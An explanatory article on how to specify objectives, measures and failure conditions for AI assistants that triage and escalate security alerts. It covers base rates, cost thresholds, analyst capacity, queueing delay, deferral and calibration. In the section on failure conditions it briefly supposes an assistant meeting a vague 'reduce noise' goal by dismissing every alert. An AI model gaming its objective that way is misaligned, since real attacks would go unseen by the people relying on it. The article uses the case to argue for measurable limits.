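# Objectives and failure criteria for AI that triages and escalates security alerts

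## What a triage assistant decides, and what a specification of it contains

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its daily work starts with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be hostile. There are usually more alerts than the team's analysts can read, so many centres now use a triage assistant, a learned system that ranks alerts, recommends what to do with them, or closes and escalates them itself.

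A triage assistant can dismiss an alert that came from a real attack, which is a missed escalation, or send a person an alert that came from harmless activity, which is a needless escalation. For any given assistant, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A specification records how many of each the team will accept, how it will measure them, and what it will do when the assistant exceeds the limit.

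### The path of one alert

Suppose that at 02:14 a server in an accounts department runs an encoded command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. Attackers encode commands to hide them, but some ordinary installers also use encoded commands. A detection tool on the server matches the command to a rule, and the record goes to the central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and puts out alerts for analysts to triage.

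The alert then reaches a first-tier analyst, who either closes it or escalates it to the second and third tiers for deeper investigation. The analyst checks which account ran the command, what else the server did that hour and whether anyone had scheduled a change. If a software rollout was due at 02:00, the alert is a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate in that environment. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that an analyst can dismiss such an alert only after checking local context, because the alert itself doesn't show whether the activity was legitimate. If nothing explains the command, the analyst escalates the alert, and the team handles it and any related alerts as one incident.

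A second-tier analyst will recognize a needless escalation on finding the rollout. But a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues note, so the team may learn of a missed escalation only from the damage.

Benign triggers are common. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how detection rules change over time, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at one real centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were correct matches on activity with a business justification, 27% came from attack attempts that led to no compromise, and 0.01% came from true attacks. A specification has to say whether failed attempts count as real attacks, because the share of attack-related alerts at that centre is about 27% if they do and 0.01% if they don't. A miss rate can't be interpreted without that definition.

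### What the assistant never sees

A triage assistant receives only the alerts that detectors raise, so an attack that no detector flags is not the assistant's miss. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, separate upstream detection, which generates alerts, from downstream screening, which sorts them, and observe that the quality of detection limits the quality of screening. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives an example. An organisation has twelve directory servers, which control who may log in to what, but forwards logs from only ten. An attack on the other two raises no alert in the SIEM, so there is nothing to triage.

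People also remove alerts on purpose. Microsoft tells customers of its Security Alert Triage Agent to turn off any tuning rule that automatically resolves alerts they want triaged, since the agent does not look at resolved alerts. If someone narrows the detection rule itself, the alerts never appear at all.

An assistant's miss rate is the share of attack-related alerts that it misses, so it excludes attacks that raised no alert. An engineer who silences a noisy rule may also remove two genuine attack alerts a day. The assistant's miss rate can then stay the same or even improve while the centre as a whole detects less. A specification therefore needs a record of rule changes and log coverage alongside the assistant's own figures.

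### Judging, ranking and recommending a response

The word "triage" often covers three tasks. One is judging whether an alert is real. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) grades alerts as true positive, false positive or benign positive, where benign positive covers activity that is merely informational.

Ranking determines what a person should look at first. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) argue in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* that this is separate from deciding whether an incident is genuine, since a genuine incident may still be low priority if its impact is small. Their system breaks each incident into components, such as its severity, the detector that fired and whether a critical machine is involved. It gives more weight to components that are rare across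 many customers, then sorts the queue by total weight without ruling any incident false.

Recommending a response means proposing what to do, for example cutting the accounts server off from the network. Errors here do a different kind of harm, since isolating the server would stop the payroll run if the 02:14 command was the rollout. Freitas and Gharib suggest that fully automatic action would need about 99% confidence, because a wrong action can disable a critical system, and they consider that threshold often impractical.

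Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others, so each needs its own measure. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing a filter at a fixed false-negative rate. They recommend scoring a ranker on how close to the top it puts the right alerts in a list as long as the analysts' daily caseload.

### How much the assistant may do alone

Authority is a separate matter from task. The same judgement can do very different things depending on what the team lets follow from it.

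An assistant that only ranks alerts leaves all of them in the queue, but if analysts can read only 100 out of 2,000, the outcome for the alert in position 101 is much the same as if it had been dismissed. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, which would be 95% in this example. A specification for a ranking assistant should count an alert as dismissed once it has sat unread for a stated time.

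An assistant that *recommends* leaves the decision to a person. In one example from Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, an automated sequence of steps pauses at a yes-or-no question. The analyst reads a summary in which the agent rates the alert as very probably real, then chooses whether to close the case or escalate it to the second tier.

An assistant that *closes* alerts acts before anyone looks at them. Microsoft's agent resolves the alerts it classes as false positives and leaves those it classes as true positives open for an analyst. It therefore closes alerts on its own, and closing an alert is the decision people are least likely to revisit.

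A team can move between these degrees by changing settings, without replacing the model. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows how to close alerts automatically when a false-positive verdict has high confidence, and send them to manual review when confidence is low or medium. According to Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026), the software company Elastic offers Manual, Assisted and Supervised modes for its agents, and only Supervised lets selected actions run before an analyst approves them. When an analyst approves an action, the system logs it as the analyst's own decision, so a count of closures by name would hide the agent's part in a mistake. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) has a finer scale of five levels, from manual work to full autonomy. The important distinction for failure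 criteria is whether a person sees the alert before it closes.

Teams should check whether their assistant closes alerts automatically. Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow* lists automatic closing as on by default for false-positive verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 or more, but an article by Elastic describes the feature as off until the customer enables it.

### One team, one day

A hypothetical team receives 2,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. The base rate, or share of alerts that come from real attacks, is therefore 0.5%. That is fifty times the share Yang and colleagues measured, so the example is fairly easy. The team's analysts can review 100 escalations a day. Its assistant closes and escalates alerts itself, escalating 95% of attack alerts and 4% of harmless ones.

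| Alerts per day | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a real attack | 9.5 | 0.5 (missed escalations) | 10 |
| From harmless activity | 79.6 (needless escalations) | 1,910.4 | 1,990 |
| Total | 89.1 | 1,910.9 | 2,000 |

The fractions are daily averages: half a missed escalation a day is one every two days. Four measures come straight from the table.

- **Miss rate**, the share of attack-related alerts that the assistant dismisses: 0.5 / 10 = 5%.
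- **Escalation load**, the number or share of all alerts that go to people: 89.1 a day, or 4.5%. This fits within the 100 reviews available.
- **Benign escalation fraction**, the share of escalated alerts that turn out harmless: 79.6 / 89.1 = 89%. Only about 11% of what analysts open is real.
- **Reliability of dismissals**, the share of dismissed alerts that really were harmless: 1,910.4 / 1,910.9 = 99.97%.

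Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The assistant scores 96.0%. A program that dismissed every alert would miss every attack but score 99.5%, because 1,990 of the 2,000 alerts are harmless. The reliability of dismissals, the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless, has a similar flaw. The same program would score 99.5% on it, so even a perfect assistant could score only half a percentage point higher.

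The benign escalation fraction is also misleading on its own. The term comes from *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), which defines it as one minus precision and sets 10% as the strictest limit. An assistant that escalated one blatant attack a day and dismissed the other nine would score zero, the best possible result. The 10% limit is also harder to meet when attacks are rarer. Half of the alerts in the paper's test were threats. To meet the limit with the invented team's alerts and still catch 9.5 attacks a day, an assistant could escalate only about one of the 1,990 daily harmless alerts.

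The miss rate and the escalation load define the operating point. Moving the assistant's threshold, the score above which it escalates, changes both. The best operating point depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

A confidence setting such as Elastic's 0.85 is a threshold of this sort, not a limit on missed attacks. Suppose the score were perfectly calibrated, so that 85% of the alerts scored at 0.85 were harmless and the other 15% were attacks. For the invented team, 0.5% of all alerts are attacks, so an alert closed at the cut-off would be thirty times as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. The number of missed attacks depends on how many alerts score near the cut-off, which can't be read from the setting.

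The miss rate also depends on whether a team counts alerts or incidents. One intrusion may raise three alerts, and the team catches it if the assistant escalates any one of them. If errors were independent, an assistant with a 5% miss rate per alert would miss all three in about one of every 8,000 intrusions. But errors on related alerts are rarely independent. An assistant that mistakes an attacker for a system administrator will probably make the same mistake on all three. The figures here count alerts, and a team that counts incidents has to say so.

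### From an objective to a failure condition

Teams give assistants goals like "reduce noise safely", which no observation could show an assistant had failed to meet. If the goal is taken to mean fewer open alerts, an assistant can meet it by dismissing every alert. People respond to loose targets in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that measuring ticket counts or closing times pushes staff to mark alerts as false positives quickly instead of investigating them.

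Google Cloud recommends that centres choose something to measure and then set a target value for it, as the engineers who keep large websites running do. A failure condition needs a few more parts. The *objective* is what the team wants. An *observable behaviour* is something the assistant does that affects the objective, and a *measure* turns that behaviour into a number. The *limit* and the *time window* determine when the number counts as a breach, and the *response* is what happens then. The vague goal contains two objectives, and each needs its own failure condition.

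| Link | "Reduce noise" | "Safely" |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Analysts receive no more than they can review | Alerts from real attacks reach a person |
| Observable behaviour | The assistant escalates an alert | The assistant dismisses an alert from a staged attack |
| Measure | Escalations per day | Share of staged-attack alerts dismissed |
| Limit | 100 | 10% |
| Time window | Average over 7 days | 30 days, with 100 staged alerts |
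| Response | Engineers trace the rules behind the rise; nobody moves the threshold without rechecking the miss rate | The assistant loses authority to close alerts of the types it missed; analysts reopen its recent dismissals of those types |

Noise is judged on a weekly average because daily counts vary. If an assistant that is working properly averages 89 escalations a day, it would exceed 100 by chance on roughly one day in ten, and the team would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Its weekly average would exceed 100 by chance in fewer than one week in a thousand. Real alerts come in bursts, so a team should check these rates against its own history.

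The chain for safety relies on staged attacks because real misses are hard to find. The team can spare about 11 reviews a day, and roughly one dismissal in 3,800 is wrong, so re-examining a random sample of dismissals would find about one missed attack a year. Chismon recommends exercises in which friendly testers imitate attackers, to see whether a centre detects and responds in time. The correct answers for the alerts from these exercises are already known. The limit is 10 dismissals in 100 such alerts. If the assistant's true miss rate is 5%, it will exceed the limit only about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 10%, it will do so about 40% of the time, and at 20% it almost certainly will. This condition therefore catches a serious decline but can overlook a moderate one. It also covers only the attacks that the testers thought to imitate.

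The response revokes the assistant's authority to close alerts only for certain alert types, because analysts can review just 100 of the 2,000 alerts that arrive each day. If every closure again needed a person's approval, the other 1,900 would sit unread.

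## Theory: costs, base rates and limited analyst time

The invented team's assistant misses 5% of attack alerts and sends people 89 alerts a day. Whether that is a good operating point depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Write p for the probability that an alert came from a real attack, C_FN for the cost of dismissing a real attack (a false negative) and C_FP for the cost of escalating harmless activity (a false positive). Dismissing the alert costs p × C_FN on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is therefore cheaper whenever

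p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The probability threshold for escalating an alert depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.091. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

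Ten of the team's 2,000 daily alerts come from attacks, so an alert about which nothing else is known has a p of 0.005. That is five times the threshold set by the second ratio. Before the assistant has sorted any alerts, the rule therefore requires escalating all 2,000, but the analysts can review only 100.

Sorting helps, because a good assistant gives most harmless alerts a p far below 0.005. Suppose the assistant's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless alerts and one for attacks, with centres 3.4 standard deviations apart. A cut-off between them can then match the team's present figures, escalating 95% of attacks and 4% of harmless alerts. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the rule would escalate only 18 alerts a day and miss 21% of attacks. At 1,000 to 1, it would miss 1.5% of attacks but escalate 230 alerts a day, more than twice as many as the analysts can read. The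 formula does not include the number of analysts, so costs alone cannot set the rule.

### The price of a review

The usual repair is to charge for analyst time. Let λ be the price of one review, which the team pays whether the alert turns out to be an attack or not. Escalating now costs λ + (1 − p) × C_FP, and the threshold becomes

p > (C_FP + λ) / (C_FP + C_FN).

C_FP must then leave out the reviewer's time, or the team counts it twice. It covers only the other harm of a needless escalation, such as an interrupted payroll run.

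A team can choose λ by raising it until the load fits analysts' capacity. At 1,000 to 1, the invented team needs a λ of about 3.9 times C_FP, which raises the threshold to 0.0049. The assistant then escalates exactly 100 alerts a day and misses 4.4% of attacks. At 10 to 1, the load is only 18 alerts a day, so analysts have time to spare and λ is zero. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) sets up the same problem with a charge per review and a separate capacity limit, and solves it by adjusting a multiplier until the load falls to the limit.

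The price is also the value of one more review a day, so if the team can hire at less than 3.9 × C_FP per review, it should hire before it raises the threshold.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson starts with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick ones.

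Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and servers that produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records are intrusive. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% would lower the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%. But if the site tolerated 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

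The same arithmetic explains why only 11% of the invented team's escalations are real attacks. Before the assistant looks at an alert, the odds that it is an attack are 1 to 199. An escalation multiplies those odds by 23.75, because the assistant escalates 95% of attacks and 4% of harmless alerts. Yang and colleagues found that attacks made up only 0.01% of alerts at a real centre. At that rate, about one in 420 of the same assistant's escalations would be a real attack.

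*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) estimates how many analysts a network would need to examine its false alarms. A network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day receives about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them and an analyst can examine 12 an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift. This estimate overstates the practical problem, because tools can group packets into sessions and merge repeated alerts, and Erbacher recommends research into such steps. The figure is best read as a reason to count false alarms per day instead of quoting a small percentage.

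Erbacher also found that papers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Some divide false alarms by all harmless events, some divide by all alarms, and some report the share of attacks missed. For the invented team, these three definitions give 4%, 89% and 5%. A specification that limits the "false alarm rate" without giving a formula could mean any of them.

Under the cost threshold, an assistant whose escalations are mostly harmless has not necessarily failed. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a needless escalation and analysts have time to spare, even an alert with a 1% chance of being real is worth investigating. Axelsson's case against frequent false alarms depends on a further claim, that a guard who sees mostly false alarms soon ignores them all. No experiments on this existed in computer security in 2000, and Axelsson relied on research about operators in power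 stations, paper mills and ships. A high benign escalation fraction only takes up analysts' time unless it also makes them less attentive. In that case they miss more real attacks, and the formula does not include those misses.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between investigating every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting can help if more evidence arrives. A second escalation of the same activity, based on independent evidence, would multiply the invented team's odds by another 23.75, raising the probability to 74%. Related alerts are seldom independent, so the real gain would be smaller, and waiting also gives an attacker more time.

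### Three ways to state the trade-off

A team can minimise expected cost, as above. It can cap the miss rate and accept the smallest load that meets the cap. Or it can cap the load and accept the fewest misses that the cap allows. The invented assistant, with its two bell curves, gives these results:

| What the team fixes | Escalations per day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio of 10 to 1 | 18 | 21% |
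| Cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 | 230 | 1.5% |
| Miss rate of at most 5% | 89 | 5% |
| Miss rate of at most 1% | 293 | 1% |
| Load of at most 100 | 100 | 4.4% |

All five rows describe the same model at different thresholds, so choosing a miss rate also determines the number of escalations per day. No threshold gives this team both a 1% miss rate and 100 escalations a day. Meeting both targets would require the assistant to catch 99% of attacks while escalating only 4.5% of harmless alerts, and at that detection rate it now escalates 14% of them. The team would need a better model, fewer alerts from the detectors, or roughly three times as many analysts.

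**Minimising cost** requires the cost of a missed attack, the cost of a needless escalation and a trustworthy p for each alert. It gives a reason for every decision and can treat a payroll server differently from a test machine. But the results depend heavily on the ratio of the two costs, and few people can defend an estimate of it. A team that doesn't know whether a missed attack costs ten or 1,000 times as much as a needless escalation can't tell whether to review 18 alerts a day or 230.

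**Capping the miss rate** avoids putting a price on a breach, but it requires labelled attacks that resemble future ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on web requests, using fast models that either close a request or escalate it for closer inspection. One rule was conformal, meaning that it set its threshold from labelled examples so as to close no more than 5% of attacks, as long as future attacks come from the same mix. On attack families that the models had seen, the rule closed about 5% or less, with small excesses for two models. In tests on whole families that had been held out, the rule closed at most 2.5% of any family with a model called Jev. With ModernBERT, it closed 65% of the held-out path-traversal attacks, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's own folder. Both models had the same guarantee, and a team that chose ModernBERT could not have foreseen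 this failure from the results on known families.

**Capping the load** requires the least knowledge. The team ranks its alerts and reads from the top for as many hours as its analysts have, without needing to know costs or calibrated probabilities. The results then depend heavily on the ranking. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a team that worked through the ten highest-scored case files each day found 46% of attacks with one way of combining signals and 16% with another.

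A cap on alert volume can discard real attacks on busy days. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded activity under a rolling cap of ten alerts. Earlier alerts had filled the quota, so the cap discarded both candidates labeled as attacks, even though four of the five detectors in the group had voted for them. A higher cap recovered both. The two candidates belonged to one episode, so the replay doesn't measure how often this happens. In a second test, a cap of ten kept both attack campaigns, while a cap of five lost both.

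An attacker might fill the quota on purpose. *Where the Numbers Come From* notes earlier work in which padding an attack with extra activity increased the number of alerts without hiding the attack. Planning models can overlook this. Ndichu and colleagues note that a 2019 simulation of alert selection under limited analyst capacity has a static threat model, so its attackers never adapt to the quota.

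Teams often try to enforce a load cap with a score threshold fixed in advance, but this only indirectly limits the number of alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* chose thresholds meant to allow ten false positives a day and then froze them. Most of the methods that combined several signals averaged between 8.7 and 9.4 a day, and two averaged about 11. For every tuned method of this kind, between two and four of the seven simulated environments went over ten. Enforcing a cap requires counting alerts and deciding what happens to any that exceed it.

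Whichever form a team picks, it sets a relative cost for the two kinds of error, perhaps without knowing it. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) calculated this ratio for a bank-fraud benchmark. The benchmark's goal is to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting 5% of honest applicants, which implies that a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a wrong rejection. Under the bell-curve assumption, the invented team's present threshold implies a ratio of about 166 to 1 if reviews are free. Calculating the ratio before approving a limit is useful because an absurd one suggests that the limit is wrong.

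### When overload becomes delay

A daily capacity of 100 does not mean that 100 escalations a day will go smoothly. Alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when the team can keep up on average. Queueing theory writes μ for the rate at which a team completes work. By custom it also writes λ for the rate at which work arrives, which has nothing to do with the price λ above, so the arrival rate appears here as λ_arrivals. In the simplest model, with random arrivals, random review times and the whole team acting as one reviewer around the clock, the average time from escalation to finished review is

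1 / (μ − λ_arrivals).

If the team can handle μ = 100 alerts a day and 90 arrive, the average delay is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. With 99 arrivals it is a full day, so a 10% increase in load makes the delay ten times as long. If the team works in order of arrival, about 4% of alerts take more than eight hours at 90 arrivals a day, and about 72% do at 99. At 100 or more, the average delay keeps growing. A team that receives 110 a day adds ten alerts to its backlog every day and has 300 waiting after a month.

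The first failure condition for the invented team allowed an average of 100 escalations a day. In this model, the queue breaks down at that limit. To keep average turnaround to four hours, the team can take at most 94 escalations a day. Real alerts come in bursts and most teams have fewer analysts at night, so the safe limit is probably lower. An attack alert that waits a day still counts as a correct escalation in the outcome table, even though the attacker has had that day to act.

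Each extra escalation also makes other alerts wait longer. At 50 arrivals a day, it adds about an hour of total waiting across all the alerts in the queue. At 90 it adds one day, and at 99 it adds 100 days. The price λ should therefore rise steeply as the queue fills, and a threshold based on one fixed price will be too strict on quiet days and too loose on busy ones.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compared a fixed threshold with a policy that adjusts to analyst capacity. When the simulation halved the number of analysts, 77% of the fixed threshold's alerts expired before anyone reviewed them, against 12% under the adjusting policy, which raised fewer alerts. With a full team, the fixed threshold caught a slightly larger share of fraud before the money moved (0.565 against 0.516), but with half the analysts it caught a much smaller share (0.244 against 0.402).

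The results were different for money lost. A variant of the fixed rule also blocked the highest-scoring payments without review. This variant lost the least money when there were plenty of analysts, and at half capacity there was no clear difference in the simulation between it and the adjusting policy. Automatic blocking keeps payments out of the analysts' queue, which makes it attractive where a wrong block does little harm, but that isn't the case when an accounts server is isolated by mistake.

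### Deferring to a person as a third option

An assistant that can contain attacks itself has three choices for each alert: close it, act on it, or hand it to a person. The standard theory goes back to the reject rule Chow studied in 1970. Under this rule, a classifier incurs a fixed penalty for declining to decide, so it should decline whenever the expected loss from its best guess is higher than that penalty.

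Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a missed attack 1,000 and the wrongful isolation of a machine 100, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. The assistant should close an alert when the probability p of an attack is below 0.1%, isolate the machine when p is above 99%, and defer to a reviewer in between. The upper threshold happens to match the roughly 99% confidence that Freitas and Gharib suggest for fully automatic action. An assistant that may only close or escalate alerts should escalate whenever p is above 0.1%.

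Chow's rule doesn't consider who receives the deferred case. If analysts find the assistant's hardest alerts just as hard, those reviews are wasted, and analysts would do more good reviewing alerts where they have information the model lacks. Learning to defer, a line of work begun by Madras and colleagues in 2018, trains a second model to predict whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right on each case.

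Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, list reasons why the idea is hard to use in practice, with fraud teams as their example:

- Training needs a human decision on every past case, but analysts have only seen the cases that someone sent them.
- The method picks the best decision-maker for each case separately, so it could send everything to the strongest analyst.
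- Training both models together lets the classifier neglect the cases it expects to hand over. If the analysts are away, it performs badly on exactly those.

The last problem would hurt a security team working overnight, and it also rules out using the classifier to advise analysts on the alerts they receive.

Later work has dealt with some of this. The method from Alves and colleagues needs only one analyst's decision per past case, and it assigns cases in batches so that nobody exceeds a daily limit. In tests on bank-fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, which had the lower of two alert rates and the lowest cost per false positive, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The simulated analysts' mistakes followed a formula, so the test shows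 that the method can exploit regular patterns of error, but not that real teams have such patterns. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of expert answers needed for training to below 40% with no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't limit anyone's daily workload.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) accounts for the queue of posts awaiting human review on a social platform, where software decides which posts people should review. Lykouris and Weng point out that fixed thresholds overload reviewers at some hours and leave them idle at others. Their rule sends a post to review when the expected harm of leaving it to the software exceeds the estimated delay that reviewing it would cause, based on the number of similar posts already waiting. They proved that relying only on software, or only on people, does worse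 than an ideal policy by an amount that grows in proportion to how long posts stay live. With their rule, the gap grows only with the square root of that time.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived the best policy for a language model backed by a queue of experts. The model should defer when

c_e × (1 − h) > M(b),

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer, h is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, and M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral when b cases are already waiting. M(b) includes both the direct cost of a review and the extra delay for future cases. It is the price λ again, recalculated from the backlog at every decision. In their experiments this brought no benefit when experts cleared each case at once, and it became essential when they didn't.

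Both papers address a problem that every triage team shares. People supply the right answer only for the cases they review, so a system that overestimates its accuracy on some type of case stops sending that type for review and never gets the answers that would correct the error. Saketos and colleagues make their algorithm assume the worst accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it keeps sending poorly understood cases to the experts. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place for posts that are worth reviewing mainly for what the system can learn from the answer, with at most one such post waiting at a time. A security team could do something similar by reviewing a few alerts a day that the assistant would have closed.

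Neither paper tested its rule on security alerts. Saketos and colleagues used mathematics and medical exam questions, and assumed that the experts always answer correctly.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The theory can also account for analyst error. If analysts recognise only 90% of the attacks that reach them, escalating an attack saves 0.9 × C_FN on average, and the threshold rises to (C_FP + λ) / (C_FP + 0.9 × C_FN). When C_FN is much larger than C_FP, this is an increase of about 11%, so the rule hardly changes.

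Aljumaily and colleagues simulated three layers of detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts who review flagged events confirm 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events. As the share of flagged events that analysts review rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the final detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The researchers conclude that reviewing every flagged event is not the best way to detect attacks.

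The result depends on what happens to unreviewed events. In this model the system acts on all of them automatically, so every unreviewed attack counts as caught and human review can only lower detection. That may describe a mail filter that quarantines whatever it flags, but in most security centres an alert that nobody reads leads to no action. If unreviewed attacks count as missed, the same equations give the opposite trend, with detection rising from 0.106 at 12% review to 0.885 at full review.

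The paper also recommends a level of review between none and all, but its equations don't produce one. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed, so with fixed costs per error the best share is always none or all. On the paper's figures, with attacks making up 2% of events, full review is better unless a missed attack costs more than about 70 times as much as a wrong automatic action. An intermediate optimum would need something the model leaves out. It could arise if analysts become less accurate as their workload grows, which the paper names as future work. It could also arise if alerts were chosen for review by score, since the simulation picks them at random. The 90% figure for analysts is also an assumption, and measured error rates have to come from experiments on people.

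### Calibration

Every threshold in this theory applies to p, the probability of an attack, but an assistant produces a score. The score is calibrated if, among all alerts that receive a score of 0.10, about 10% really are attacks. A model can rank alerts very well and still be badly calibrated. A load cap still works in that case because it uses only the ranking, but a cost threshold needs calibrated scores.

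The most common cause is probably a change of base rate. Suppose a model is trained on data in which half the alerts are attacks, and is perfectly calibrated on that data. A score of 0.90 then means odds of 9 to 1. In the invented team's stream, the starting odds are 1 to 199 rather than even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of 4.3%. An analyst who reads 0.90 as the probability of an attack will overestimate it about twentyfold. Engineers can correct for this if they know both base rates and if attacks look the same in both places, as does harmless activity.

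*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule for deferral also stops giving the best trade-off when estimates of p contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its tests used satellite-type sensor images, but the argument doesn't depend on the kind of data.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated how calibration and a cost-based threshold might affect alert triage. They treated network traffic records from UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark for intrusion detection, as individual alerts and trained two standard classifiers on them. They then compared three escalation rules. The baseline escalated any alert with a raw score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" condition raised that threshold to 0.7, to represent analysts who trust only high confidence. The "aligned" condition calibrated the scores and escalated at 0.091, the threshold for a cost ratio of 10 to 1. Cost in the table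 is ten times the number of misses plus the number of needless escalations.

| Classifier and condition | Missed attacks | Needless escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
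| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The drop in missed attacks is very large, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from calibration. The aligned condition both calibrated the scores and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.091, and no condition applied the lower threshold to the raw scores. Lowering the threshold on any reasonable score will catch more attacks. The aligned condition also had a safety rule that escalated alerts with calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55 even if they fell below the threshold, but the rule never changed a decision because those scores were all above 0.091.

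The harm from misaligned confidence is less consistent than the paper suggests. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 added almost 9,000 misses with logistic regression but 109 with the random forest. Total cost for the random forest fell slightly because needless escalations dropped by a third.

No analysts took part in this work. The 0.5 and the 0.7 are assumptions about how people would respond to a display, and the 40-participant study described in the paper is still only planned. The simulation also had no limit on reviews, so the extra 6,000 to 7,400 needless escalations cost one unit each and caused no delays. The simulation does support the cost formula, which puts the cut-off far below 0.5 if misses cost ten times as much as false alarms.

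Calibration is hardest to check at the low scores where a security team most needs it. At a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, the decision depends on whether alerts that score around 0.001 really contain one attack in a thousand. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, a team would have to review about 3,000 such alerts and find no attacks. The invented team can spare about 11 reviews a day, so this would take nine months, and attackers and detection rules would have changed by then.

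## Field studies of analysts and alert fatigue

The cost formulas assume that analysts complete a fixed number of reviews a day with a fixed error rate. Researchers have studied how real analysts handle alerts by interviewing them, working beside them and going through their records. These studies describe the work well but report few error rates, because a security operations centre seldom finds out which of its closed alerts came from attacks.

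### Two meanings of "false positive"

For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC staff, who objected to the number of alerts but did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic tried to find out why in *99% False Positives* (2022). They surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain.

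Analysts use the term "false positive" for two different things. A *false alarm* has no security event behind it. One analyst described a customer who sells a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command, so every sale sets off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. A *benign trigger* comes from a rule that worked as intended. The same analyst mentioned rules that detect outdated versions of Java, which fire constantly because so many companies still run those versions.

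The 99% in the paper's title was one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured error rate, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of those alarms were benign triggers. In the survey, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

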